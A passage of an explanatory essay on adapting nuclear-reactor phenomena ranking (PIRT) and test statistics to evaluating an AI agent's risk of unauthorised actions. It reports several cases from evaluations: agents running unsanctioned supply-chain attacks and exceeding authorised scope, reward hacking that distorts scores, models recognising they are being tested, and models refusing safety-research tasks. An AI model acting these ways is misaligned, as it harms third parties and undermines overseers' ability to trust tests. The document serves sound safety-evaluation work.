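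Grouping the phenomena reduces the number of pairwise comparisons. Dimenna and Larson divided the accident they studied into time intervals, compared the parts of the reactor within each interval, and then compared the phenomena within each part. If the overnight agent's panel sorted its ten phenomena into two groups of five, it would need 10 comparisons within each group and one between the groups, or 21 in all. But the grouping can affect the result. Dimenna and Larson gave the top phenomenon in each group the group's full weight, so that large groups would not dilute the weight of their most important members. This made some minor phenomena look more important than they were. They accepted the distortion because they only wanted to identify the most important phenomena.

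That makes the method a poor way to decide what to leave out. Its weights are also relative, so one phenomenon will always rank first, even if all ten are trivial. The method covers knowledge only if the panel makes a second full set of comparisons. Dimenna and Larson suggest that a group can agree on a single set of judgements, which saves time, but the record would then not show a split like the one over coordination.

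An ordinary vote is therefore the better way to handle the full list. Pairwise comparisons are useful afterwards if the panel has flagged more phenomena than the company can test. Ranking five flagged phenomena takes each member only ten comparisons. The question for each pair can also be concrete: if the company could remove only one of these two problems before tonight's run, which removal would do more to reduce the probability of an unauthorised action?

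## Checking the ranking against measured effects

A panel member who ranks persistence high is predicting that it at least doubles the rate of unauthorised actions. Evaluators can test this by creating the panel's mild and severe conditions, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the rates. If the rates are 1% and 1.05%, the panel should lower the rank, regardless of how many members voted for it.

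Reactor rankings need checking too. Gol-Mohamad, Modarres and Mosleh compared three tables for large loss-of-coolant accidents in similar reactors in *Modified Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT) for Uncertainty Analysis* (2006). They found large differences, which they called a serious issue. Some of the differences came from definitions, since some tables included the plant's starting conditions and others kept mostly to physical processes.

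### Ranking by a computer code's response

Engineers can check a ranking without a real reactor accident by changing an input to a safety code and seeing how far the calculated temperature moves. In *Quantitative Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (QPIRT) for Reactor Safety Analysis*, Buongiorno and Yurko (2011) proposed ranking processes by how much the code's output responds to them, in order to estimate the uncertainty of the calculated result. This estimate requires running the code many times with different input values, so engineers can vary only a few inputs. Expert panels had traditionally guided the choice. But if the output barely responds to a process, varying that process reveals little about the output's uncertainty, even if every expert ranks it high.

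A year later, Buongiorno and Yurko's *Quantitative Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (QPIRT) for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* described the method in two steps. The top-down step sets every input to its normal value and uses the code's governing equations to find the processes that control the result. This is quick because it doesn't require thousands of runs. The bottom-up step examines the code's models of those processes to find the individual inputs worth varying, and a statistical screen removes any that contribute little. Buongiorno and Yurko tried the method on an accident in which a reactor loses all its main feedwater, using the code RELAP5. Yurko's 2014 thesis, *Uncertainty quantification in safety codes using a Bayesian approach*, used the shortened list to build a surrogate model, which is a faster approximation of the full code.

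A code can show the effects only of processes its programmers included. If it assumes that fuel fragments stay where they are, it will show no effect from their movement. When a panel ranks a process highly but the code shows little effect, the experts may have overrated the process, or the code may leave it out or model it badly.

### Effect and uncertainty

Gol-Mohamad and colleagues still relied on experts but gave each phenomenon two ranks. The first, thermal-hydraulic importance, reflects how much the phenomenon affects the calculated result, which they judged by comparing phenomena in pairs. The second, uncertainty importance, reflects how much engineers can trust the code's model of the phenomenon. For example, decay heat, which radioactive material in the fuel gives off after the chain reaction stops, has a large effect on cladding temperature, but engineers can predict it well, so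 its uncertainty importance is low.

The demonstration of the method used an experiment at LOFT, a 50-megawatt test reactor built as a 1/60-scale model of a commercial plant. Among the fuel-rod phenomena, the weight of heat already stored in the fuel fell from 0.74 in the first phase of the accident to 0.07 in the last, while the weight of decay heat rose from 0.06 to 0.36. Neither made the final list of nine phenomena, which required at least a medium rank on both scales.

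The demonstration is weak evidence that the ranks were right. Few experts were available, and Gol-Mohamad and colleagues say that confirming the results would take more expertise. Their procedure includes a sensitivity analysis to confirm the ranks, but they report no results from it. The code also underestimated the maximum cladding temperature, calculating 1,050 kelvins when the experiment measured 1,170. At one point the paper defines its uncertainty scale backwards, with "high" meaning good knowledge, a mistake that would make votes impossible to interpret if it appeared on a ballot.

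The reason for using two ranks is still sound. Suppose that a 1% change in one input moves the calculated temperature by 20 degrees, and engineers know that input to within 1%. A 1% change in a second input moves the temperature by only 5 degrees, but engineers know it only to within 20%. Error in the first input could put the result off by 20 degrees, and error in the second could put it off by about 100.

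A first-order sensitivity index combines effect and uncertainty in one number. If $Y$ is the figure of merit and $X_i$ is one input, the index is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(E[Y \mid X_i]\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

$E[Y \mid X_i]$ is the average outcome when $X_i$ has a particular value and everything else varies as usual. The numerator is the variance of that average as $X_i$ changes, and the denominator is the total variance of the outcome. An index of 0.4 means that learning the true value of $X_i$ would, on average, remove 40% of the variance in the outcome. The index is called "first-order" because it counts the effect of $X_i$ averaged over everything else and leaves out any extra effect of particular combinations.

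### Fuel relocation in the 2001 tables

The movement of broken fuel into a swollen part of its rod, called fuel relocation, shows how hard it can be to say whether a rank was right. It appears in five rows of the NRC's 2001 tables, including the two described earlier:

| What the panel ranked | Importance ratio | Knowledge ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Relocation in whole-plant calculations | 17 | 0 |
| Relocation in calculations for a single rod | 58 | 50 |
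| Its effect on temperature during a test of a fuelled rod | 64 | 79 |
| The time at which it happens during the test | 43 | 43 |
| Where the fuel has gone, and whether it still sticks to the cladding, after the test | 100 | 30 |

These ranks are compatible, because the first is about the results of a plant code and the last is about a measurement. The panel called that measurement "possibly the only way to quantify a potentially significant effect". A panel can reasonably want to measure an effect because it can't yet calculate it.

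The low rank for whole-plant calculations is still open to question. Relocation puts more heat-producing fuel in the swollen section of a rod and narrows the gap between fuel and cladding there. Both changes are local, so they might hardly affect the flow of water through the plant, but the extra heat could affect peak cladding temperature (the temperature at the hottest spot), which the panel gave as its example of a plant code's result.

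Other analysts also differed on the importance of relocation. Gol-Mohamad and colleagues, who used the 2001 tables as one of their starting points, gave it as an example of a phenomenon with low thermal-hydraulic importance. But one of the three tables they compared, from Westinghouse and the Electric Power Research Institute, lists relocation among the models for the hottest rod.

Engineers could make a direct check by running a plant code with the fuel in place and again with the fuel moved, then comparing the peak temperatures. They would have to try a wide range of movements because the panel knew so little about relocation. Experiments could narrow the range. Researchers had already seen relocation in three test reactors, and Argonne National Laboratory was planning to heat 30-centimetre segments of used fuel rods, some until they burst. The laboratory would record any movement of the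 fuel and its effect on temperatures along the rod.

The NRC's later exercise on broken fuel also covered the consequences for the accidents that plants must be designed to withstand. It was part of a series on new fuels and on fuel that stays in the reactor longer. The series was partly meant to help the agency develop the tools it uses to check companies' calculations. The exercise shows that the agency still needed expert advice on relocation more than twenty years after the 2001 tables. It doesn't show that the 2001 panel was wrong about whole-plant calculations, because it dealt with a wider question and served later licensing decisions.

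### Changing one thing about an agent

AI evaluators have no counterpart to a reactor safety code, so they have to run the agent. An advantage of running it is that they may see responses to a change that nobody thought to model. Evaluators would give the agent the same bugs in a copy of the company's systems, randomly assign runs to the two conditions, and compare how often it completes an unauthorised action. The table lists one suggested comparison for each kind of change.

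| What to vary | Comparison for the overnight agent | Phenomenon | What else might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | With and without the web browser | Instructions planted in retrieved content | Without documentation to read, the agent may get stuck more often |
| Permissions | The same rules, worded vaguely or precisely | Misread authorisation | Precise wording may make the agent suspect a test |
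| Instructions | A rule given once or repeated every hour | Loss of instructions over long runs | Repetition may make the rule seem more important |
| Safeguards | The sandbox with and without one known gap | Sandbox misconfiguration | The agent may take the gap as permission |
| Training | Two versions of the model, one trained to stop when blocked | Persistence | Training may change other behaviours |

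Safeguards are the easiest to vary, because an engineer can open a gap in the sandbox without changing the model. Persistence is much harder to vary on its own. Evaluators could train the agent to give up sooner, tell it to stop after one error, or have the scaffold limit its attempts. But an instruction to stop may also make the agent more careful about rules in general, and a limit on attempts restricts what the agent can do without changing its tendency to persist. If all three methods reduce unauthorised actions by a similar amount, persistence is a likely cause. If only retraining reduces them, the cause may be some other effect of the training.

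Cyber skill is no easier to isolate, because a less skilled model will probably also differ in how well it follows instructions and how long it keeps working. Removing a model's security tools would show what the tools contribute, but not what the skill contributes, because the model would still have the skill.

Evaluation awareness may be the hardest effect to measure, because evaluators can't directly control whether the agent suspects a test. Telling the agent that it is being tested is different from having it work this out for itself. Making the test more realistic might reduce the agent's suspicion, but would also change the files and websites it works with.

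Comparing finished runs where the agent persisted with those where it didn't would avoid these problems, but it would probably exaggerate the effect of persistence. A bug that can't be fixed by permitted means gives the agent more occasions to persist and more reason to overstep, so persistence and overstepping would occur together even if neither caused the other.

### Two small effects that combine

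Testing one change at a time can also miss the most dangerous situation. Suppose that evaluators measure these invented rates of unauthorised action:

| | Sandbox set up correctly | Sandbox misconfigured |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent stops when blocked** | 1% | 2% |
| **Agent persists when blocked** | 2% | 20% |

An evaluator who starts with neither problem and introduces one at a time will find that each adds one percentage point. Adding these effects together predicts a rate of 3% with both problems, but the actual rate is 20%. The joint effect is therefore 19 points, 17 of which appear only when the two problems occur together. This could easily happen in practice, because an agent that gives up quickly seldom finds the gap in a faulty sandbox, and a persistent agent in a sound sandbox has no gap to find.

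The order of testing also matters. If the evaluator starts with both problems and removes either one, the rate falls by 18 points. The company can therefore get most of the benefit by fixing the sandbox, without retraining the model. But nobody can say how many of the 19 points come from persistence and how many from the sandbox.

On the panel's scale, a doubling counts as high, so each problem alone would barely rank high. If the rate with each problem alone were 1.9%, both would rank medium. But when the other problem is already present, each makes an unauthorised action ten times as likely, so a member's vote on persistence depends heavily on what that member assumes about the sandbox.

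Sensitivity indices show the combined effect, but they depend on how common each problem is. Let $Y$ be the rate for a given combination of conditions, and suppose that each problem is present on half of all nights, independently of the other. Each problem then has a first-order index of 0.36. The two indices add up to 0.71 (before rounding), and the remaining 0.29 comes from the combination. With the same agent but a sandbox that is misconfigured on only 5% of nights, the index for persistence drops to 0.10 and the index for the sandbox rises to 0.50, with 0.40 left for the combination. An evaluator who runs every combination equally often therefore has to reweight the results to match how often each combination occurs on real nights before calculating the indices.

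An AI panel can still rank phenomena individually in its main table. It should then ask members which other entry would most increase the effect of each one. Switching each of ten phenomena on or off gives 1,024 combinations, too many to test. Evaluators should start with pairs in which one phenomenon creates an opening and the other makes the agent more likely to use it, such as a sandbox gap with persistence, or a planted instruction with a misread permission. For each pair, they need to test both phenomena together, each one alone, and neither. Testing pairs would still miss an effect that needs three phenomena at once.

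### When the scoring decides the result

Sometimes a phenomenon changes a measurement more than it changes what the agent does. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. METR warned that none of these figures was robust.

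The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, so the result depends mostly on how cheated runs are scored. A panel that used the time horizon as its figure of merit would have good reason to rank reward hacking high. But rescoring a cheated run doesn't show whether the model could have completed the task honestly, so the panel still wouldn't know how the model performs without reward hacking. To find out, evaluators would have to block the exploit the model used and run the task again.

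The overnight agent's figure of merit could also depend on scoring, because it counts whether an outside system "accepts" an action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 10 of 1,000 runs a public site publishes a package the agent wasn't allowed to upload. In another 30 runs, the site receives the package but holds it for human review. The rate is 1% if acceptance means publication and 4% if it means receipt. Evaluators should calculate each phenomenon's effect under both definitions. If persistence doubles the number of packages received but doesn't change the number published, the panel has to decide what "accepts" means before it can rank persistence.

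## Turning the ranking into an evaluation programme

After the panel votes, the company has to decide how to spend its testing budget. Each phenomenon scores above or below a cutoff for importance and for knowledge, which gives four combinations, each calling for a different decision. The scores below are the invented ones for the overnight agent.

| | Poorly known (knowledge ratio below 75) | Well known (75 or above) |
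|---|---|---|
| **Important (importance ratio above 75)** | Pay for new research and new tests first. Persistence (78 / 33) belongs here. | Repeat a short regression test after every change. Sandbox misconfiguration (94 / 89) belongs here. |
| **Less important (75 or below)** | Run an inexpensive screening test. Coordination (50 / 13) belongs here. | Record the reasons and spend nothing more for now. |

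A regression test checks that something that used to work still does. For the sandbox, it could be a script that spends a few minutes every evening trying a list of forbidden actions. A research project on sandbox gaps would add little, since the panel already knows what a gap would do. The NRC's 2001 panel treated some conditions of its fuel tests similarly. It considered accurate temperature measurement essential, for example, but thought experimenters only had to control such conditions well, not study them.

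A screening test looks for a large effect that the panel may have missed. With 59 independent runs, an evaluator has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of anything that happens in 5% of runs. For coordination, the evaluator could put a message from another agent on a copy of a public forum and see whether the overnight agent replies. If the agent never replies in 59 runs, coordination can keep its place in the ranking. If it replies often, the panel should vote again.

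One changed vote would move some entries across a cutoff. The company should treat these as if they were in the more demanding box, but spend the money in stages. For example, one vote could change persistence's importance rating, so a pilot of about 60 runs should come before a large test. For a disputed entry, members on each side should write down the results they expect from the same cheap tests, and the evaluators should choose a test where the predictions differ. The dispute over coordination may be about how often agents meet. If so, the evaluators could start by searching the agent's permitted websites for messages from other agents.

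### Why reactor researchers need several kinds of evidence

The NRC panel sorted its phenomena into four tables, two for experiments and two for calculations, because it expected engineers to need all four kinds of work. In an integral test, experimenters heat a fuelled rod, hold it at a nearly constant temperature, cool it slowly and then flood it with water. These tests come closest to a real accident, but the panel thought they were too expensive to make up a whole research programme.

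Separate-effects tests fill in the detail. In an oxidation test, experimenters oxidise pieces of cladding at high temperature to measure how fast the metal reacts. In a quench test, they plunge hot, oxidised cladding into water to see whether it shatters. The panel also considered a bending test, to find out whether a rod that survived the accident would survive an earthquake afterwards. Its experimental group first ranked six types of test, putting the oxidation and quench tests at the top, and then ranked the details within each type. A flagged detail, such as which alloy to use, mattered only if the test itself was worth doing.

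Engineers use calculations to relate the experiments to a real power plant. Plant codes supply the conditions that a rod would meet in an accident. Fuel-rod codes help engineers interpret an integral test and allow for the differences between the test and the plant. For example, a separate-effects test measures the rate of oxidation, a fuel-rod code uses that rate to predict how much metal a rod will lose, and an integral test shows whether a rod in that condition breaks when the water reaches it.

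### The AI counterparts

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes something close to a separate-effects test of cyber skill. In its FrontierCyber evaluation, models try to attack real software and hardware with no planted flaws. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges, but most medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any "elite" ones. The targets are realistic, but the evaluators ask the models to attack them, so the results measure the models' ability to attack rather than their tendency to do so.

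In an integral test, evaluators give the agent a realistic job and watch everything it does. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to work on safety-relevant research tasks. Evaluators should count refusals separately from clean runs, because an agent that turns down a task has no chance to sabotage it.

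Similar tests can give very different impressions of a model. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations. Such attacks hide malicious code in software that other people will install. Yet OpenAI writes in its safety overview of Astra that its own alignment evaluations found the model less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (2026) describes another simulation in which Astra received 34 serious flags over 54,218 tasks, while Sol received 73.

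These results could all be correct, because an agent may behave well on ordinary tasks and badly on the few where attacking a stranger's software would help it finish. The overnight scenario assumes the agent gets one of those few tasks, so the company should give AISI's result more weight than an average over ordinary work. The company should also check whether AISI had switched off the developer's misuse filters, as it did in its July study, because the company's own agent would probably run with them on.

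Calculation is the weakest of the counterparts, because nobody has a tested code that predicts an agent's behaviour. Evaluators can still combine results from parts of a task, but they must do so carefully. They commonly divide a dangerous task into milestones, start the agent at each one from a prepared state, and record whether it reaches the next. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what evaluators can conclude if the agent fails every time.

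The answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. In one of their examples, a task has four milestones and the agent fails ten times at each. The evaluators want 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, they can make that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual milestones, or 185 with a computer-assisted calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, they can make it for only 10. The overnight agent would keep much of its progress, since a password it finds at midnight still works at three in the morning.

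Both figures assume that the agent never has a better chance at a milestone during real use than it had in the prepared test, whatever has happened earlier in the run. The test doesn't check this. Suppose an agent passes each of two milestones on 10% of nights. Multiplying the two rates gives a 1% chance of passing both on a given night. But if the same misunderstanding about its permissions gets the agent past both, it will pass them on the same nights, and the chance of passing both is 10%.

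### The coverage table

With several kinds of test available, the company needs to see which phenomena they cover. A coverage table has a row for each phenomenon and a column for each evaluation. Each cell records up to three judgements:

- **E:** the test elicits the phenomenon, meaning that it gives the phenomenon a real chance to occur.
- **M:** the test measures the phenomenon reliably, with enough runs and a dependable way to score them.
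- **R:** the test resembles the scenario closely enough for the result to carry over.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets out similar conditions for drawing conclusions about deployment from a test. The sample must be large enough, the inputs must represent real use, and good performance must extend beyond the items tested.

The invented plan below covers four of the ten phenomena. The blocked-bug test gives the agent an hour to work on a bug it can't fix by permitted means. In the two cyber benchmarks, the agent's task is to break into copies of systems. The rehearsal consists of 20 full nights in a copy of the company's systems.

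| Phenomenon (importance / knowledge) | Blocked-bug test | Cyber benchmark A | Cyber benchmark B | Sandbox script | Full-night rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence (78 / 33) | E, M | E | E | none | E, R |
| Loss of instructions over long runs (83 / 28) | none | none | none | none | E, R |
| Cyber skill (89 / 83) | none | E, M | E, M | none | R |
| Sandbox misconfiguration (94 / 89) | none | none | none | E, M, R | E, R |

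The gap is in the second row, loss of instructions, which is important and poorly known. The short tests end before the agent has had time to forget anything. The rehearsal lasts long enough, but its 20 runs are too few to measure how often the agent breaks an early rule.

Cyber benchmark B looks redundant because it has the same marks as benchmark A in every row. Before dropping it, the evaluators should check whether the two benchmarks give similar results across several models, since they could test different skills despite having identical marks. Some overlap is useful. The blocked-bug test and the rehearsal both cover persistence, but the blocked-bug test provides many runs in an artificial setting, while the rehearsal provides a few runs in a realistic one.

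Evaluators could use the money saved on benchmark B to fill the gap. They could give the agent a prepared record of twelve hours' work, with a rule near the beginning, and see whether it obeys that rule during the next hour. They could then afford hundreds of runs. However, an agent might treat a record that someone else wrote differently from one it built itself, which is the weakness that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues identify in prepared milestones. A few full overnight runs would help to check this.

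People who build a test may grade it generously, so an evaluator should award an E only after seeing the phenomenon occur in the test at least once, if necessary with an agent deliberately altered to show it. Otherwise, if the test finds no persistence, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent never persists or the test can't detect it.

### How many runs are enough

An M depends partly on the number of runs. If an agent completes an unauthorised action with probability $p$ on each run, the chance that $n$ independent runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound $U$ is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

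$$(1-U)^n = 0.05 \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-U)}$$

An upper bound of 1% requires 299 clean runs. A bound of 0.1% requires 2,995, the figure that *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives for false alarms in the detection of AI-written text. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. If the true rate were 1% or higher, 299 runs would all come out clean no more than 5% of the time, which is different from a 95% probability that the true rate is below 1%.

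The evaluators have to fix the number of runs in advance, because the calculation no longer holds if they keep adding runs until the results look good. They should also expect some acceptable agents to fail. An agent with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without an event. A plan that allows one event needs 473 runs to support the same 1% bound.

Reviewers' time may be a tighter limit than computing time. If a reviewer needs two hours to read the record of a full night, 299 runs take about 600 hours to read. The 2,995 runs for the stricter bound take about 6,000 hours, or three years of one person's work. AI evaluators therefore face a milder version of the reactor researchers' problem, because they can run some integral tests but not enough to study every phenomenon that way.

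Repeated runs of the same bug may not be independent. Suppose the evaluators run each of 30 bugs ten times and see no events in 300 runs. If the agent's behaviour depends almost entirely on the bug, the runs count as only about 30 independent cases, and the upper bound on the event rate is about 9.5%. Different bugs may not be independent either, for example if one person wrote them all from the same template.

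For rare events, improving the test may be more efficient than adding runs. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model, that its harm rate is 0.1% or that it is 0.05%. A clean result on 520 ordinary prompts barely distinguishes them, because it is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. Kaur then imagines a procedure that elicits the harm 90% of the time if the model is unsafe and 10% of the time if it is acceptable. One clean trial of that procedure would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 clean ordinary prompts. The rates are illustrative, and finding such a procedure may be hard, but they show why a well-aimed separate-effects test can be as informative as thousands of ordinary runs, even though its results don't give the rate on a real night.

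### Reading 10 affected runs in 122

When a test does produce events, evaluators need a range for the true rate. The Wilson interval is a standard choice when events are uncommon. With an observed rate $\hat p$, $n$ runs and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

In AISI's July 2026 study, agents went beyond the test in 10 of 122 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. This interval is unreliable because the formula assumes that agents were equally likely to go beyond the test in every run and that no run affected another, and neither assumption held.

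The 122 runs came from seven models. According to AISI, 43 used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol, and both of Sol's unsanctioned actions came from a single run. The other nine affected runs must therefore have used Mythos 5.

| Model | Affected runs | Observed rate | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
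| The other five, pooled | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The overall rate of 8% depends on how many runs AISI happened to give each model, so it would badly mislead a company that planned to use Mythos 5.

The runs were also related, through the reused accounts, the faulty prompts and the two simulated networks that they shared. Statisticians allow for such links with an effective sample size. If runs come in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ measures how alike the results are within a group, it is

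$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If $m$ were 6 and $\rho$ were 0.3 (both invented values), the 122 runs would be equivalent to about 49 independent runs, and the interval would widen to roughly 3% to 19%. Even the separate intervals for each model are therefore probably too narrow. Nobody knows $\rho$ for AISI's study, so a careful evaluator would report the events for each model and task and treat any single interval as a rough guide.

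### Persistence, from vote to release

Persistence is a good entry to follow through the whole process, because the panel flagged it by a narrow margin. Everything in this example is invented. A pilot of 60 runs produces two unauthorised actions, which is enough to justify a full test. The evaluators write the specification before they start:

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Question | Does freedom to keep trying at least double the rate of completed unauthorised actions? |
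| Conditions | The scaffold either ends work on a bug after the first block or lets the agent keep trying for the full hour |
| Tasks | 800 different bugs, each of which needs a forbidden service, divided at random between the conditions |
| Authorisation | One written list of permissions, which both the agent and the scorers receive |
| Sandbox | One known gap, the same in both conditions |
| Event | A copy of an outside system accepts an action that the list does not permit |
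| Runs | 400 in each condition, fixed in advance |

The authorisation item is there because of AISI's experience. In its account of that study, OpenAI writes that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI meant to limit the agents' authority to the simulated networks, but it hadn't explicitly ruled out other uses of the internet. If the scorers and the agent are working from different boundaries, an "unauthorised action" may be partly due to a fault in the instructions.

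The test sandbox has a gap because persistence may do little harm in a sound sandbox, as the earlier example of two combined problems showed. The test can't measure the rate on a real night, when the gap should be closed, but it can show how much the freedom to keep trying matters if something else has gone wrong.

The agent completes an unauthorised action in 4 of the 400 runs where the scaffold stops it, and in 24 of the 400 where it can keep trying. The rate is six times as high in the second condition, with a 95% interval for the ratio of about 2 to 17. When the panel votes again, eight members rank persistence high and one medium, so the importance ratio rises from 78 to 94. All nine vote "partially known", because they can predict the size of the effect to within a factor of ten but not a factor of two. The knowledge ratio rises from 33 to 50.

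Persistence therefore remains flagged, but the company can still make a release decision. The NRC panel noted that safety analyses deal with partial knowledge by making bounding assumptions, which use a value at the bad end of the plausible range. The company can similarly assume that the agent will keep trying whenever the scaffold allows it. It decides to stop the agent's work on a bug after the first block, even though the agent could have fixed some of these bugs honestly.

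The company has already said it will accept an unauthorised action on at most 1% of nights when a forbidden service is in the way. It closes the sandbox gap, extends the rehearsal from 20 nights to 300, uses a different bug each night, and agrees beforehand that a single unauthorised action will stop the release. None occurs, so the upper bound on the rate is just under 1%. One would have raised it to about 1.6%.

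At the upper bound of 1%, there would still be three or four events a year if the agent faced such a bug every night. The company therefore approves 20 of these nights, in which it would expect 0.2 events at that rate. It will then review the logs and decide again. The approval also requires that the agent pass the new test for loss of instructions and that the sandbox script run cleanly each evening.

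### What a reviewer can do with the record

A safety case needs an argument as well as evidence, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds that some work on frontier AI safety cases leaves out the argument. For example, it criticises a safety case template in which evidence sits directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument explaining why the evidence supports it.

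For the overnight agent, the claim might be that unauthorised actions occur on fewer than 1% of obstructed nights, and the evidence would be 300 rehearsals without one. The argument connecting them would be that the bugs resembled the company's real ones, that the scaffold and sandbox were the same as in normal use, and that reviewers would have noticed an unauthorised action. The panel's record contains reasons for each of these premises, as well as the dissents and the grounds for dropping benchmark B. A reviewer who doubts that the bugs were realistic can challenge that premise directly.

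Feakins and colleagues also object to safety cases that developers write only when a system is ready for release. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that testing is only one part of that work. The record for persistence partly meets this objection, since the test led the company to change the scaffold, but the panel still started with an already trained model.

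A completed coverage table can easily become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that only confirms what its sponsor had already decided. The marks describe what the tests can detect, so an agent could fail every test in a fully marked table. The table has no row for a phenomenon that nobody listed, and full marks on two rows don't cover what happens when both problems occur together. An R is also a judgement about resemblance, which could be wrong if the model recognises the rehearsal as a test.

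Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks developers would do better to focus on collecting evidence than on writing safety cases. His concern about safety cases is reasonable if developers write them after deciding to release. A reviewer can check for this by asking what result would have stopped the release and when the developer wrote that down.

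## Rankings when the model changes

The company approved 20 nights for one version of the overnight agent. If the developer releases a new model a month later, the company has to decide how much of the panel's work still applies. Reactor engineers faced a similar decision when operators began leaving fuel in reactors for longer.

### Fuel used beyond the data

Engineers measure how heavily a reactor has used its fuel by burnup, the energy released per tonne of fuel, in gigawatt-days per tonne (GWd/t). A tonne of uranium that gives off 40 megawatts of heat reaches 40 GWd/t after 1,000 days.

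In the 1970s, 40 GWd/t counted as high burnup, and the data behind the safety codes and regulations went up to about that level, averaged over the most heavily used rod. Engineers believed they could extrapolate somewhat, and the NRC allowed burnups of up to 62 GWd/t, more than 50% higher. The pellet changes and faster corrosion that led to the 2001 exercise appeared beyond the range of the old data. The old measurements were still right for the fuel they described, but a ranking based on them alone would probably have left out the changed pellets.

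The 2001 panel therefore ranked its phenomena for fuel at 62 GWd/t, then considered whether each rank would remain valid up to 75 GWd/t. Those answers were extrapolations too, so they deserve less trust than the ranks beside them. The panel could at least use burnup to measure how far it was extrapolating. There is no comparable measure of how far a new AI model is from earlier ones, and nobody has a tested formula relating dangerous behaviour to capability.

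### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

After its July incident, AISI built a test of whether models would attack strangers' software without being asked. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. The tested model has to break into a named target on a private network. It usually starts with a summary of its supposed earlier attempts, all of which failed, and it appears to have internet access. The instructions list the parts of the network it may attack, which don't include the internet. A second model, usually Claude Opus 5, makes up the response to every command, so nothing real is at risk. AISI ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with the developer's cyber filters switched off.

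Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. The older GPT-5.5 did not do so in any run, though AISI tested it on fewer scenarios.

Astra's rate is more than four times Sol's, but we can't tell why from this comparison. Astra may be more willing to attack. It may also be more skilled, which could affect the rate because many runs ended when a model failed to create the online account it needed. Or it may have recognised that the targets were fake. AISI thinks this recognition may account for part of the increase, but it can't say how much. The two models differ in many ways, so even a perfectly realistic test wouldn't show which differences caused the increase. The rates also don't apply to the product that customers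 use, because the filters were off during testing.

Another test could rank the two models in the opposite order. Socket quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later reported eight models' results on AISI's test and examined the reasoning that models wrote when they stopped short of an attack.

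| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic's Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
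| Anthropic's Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two zeros in this table are not equally reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected an attack to be difficult, so a new tool, such as a working email account, might raise its rate. Opus 5.5 mostly gave reasons that an email account wouldn't affect. But Anthropic's newer models, including Opus 5.5, suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as people intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising the test.

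### A higher rate or a different ranking

A new model can be more dangerous without changing the ranking. Suppose persistence raises the old agent's rate of unauthorised actions from 1% to 3%, and the new agent's from 2% to 6%. Persistence triples the rate in both agents, so its importance stays high. But if the company's limit is 1%, the new agent exceeds it even when it doesn't persist. So after changing models, the company needs to check the overall rate as well as the ranks.

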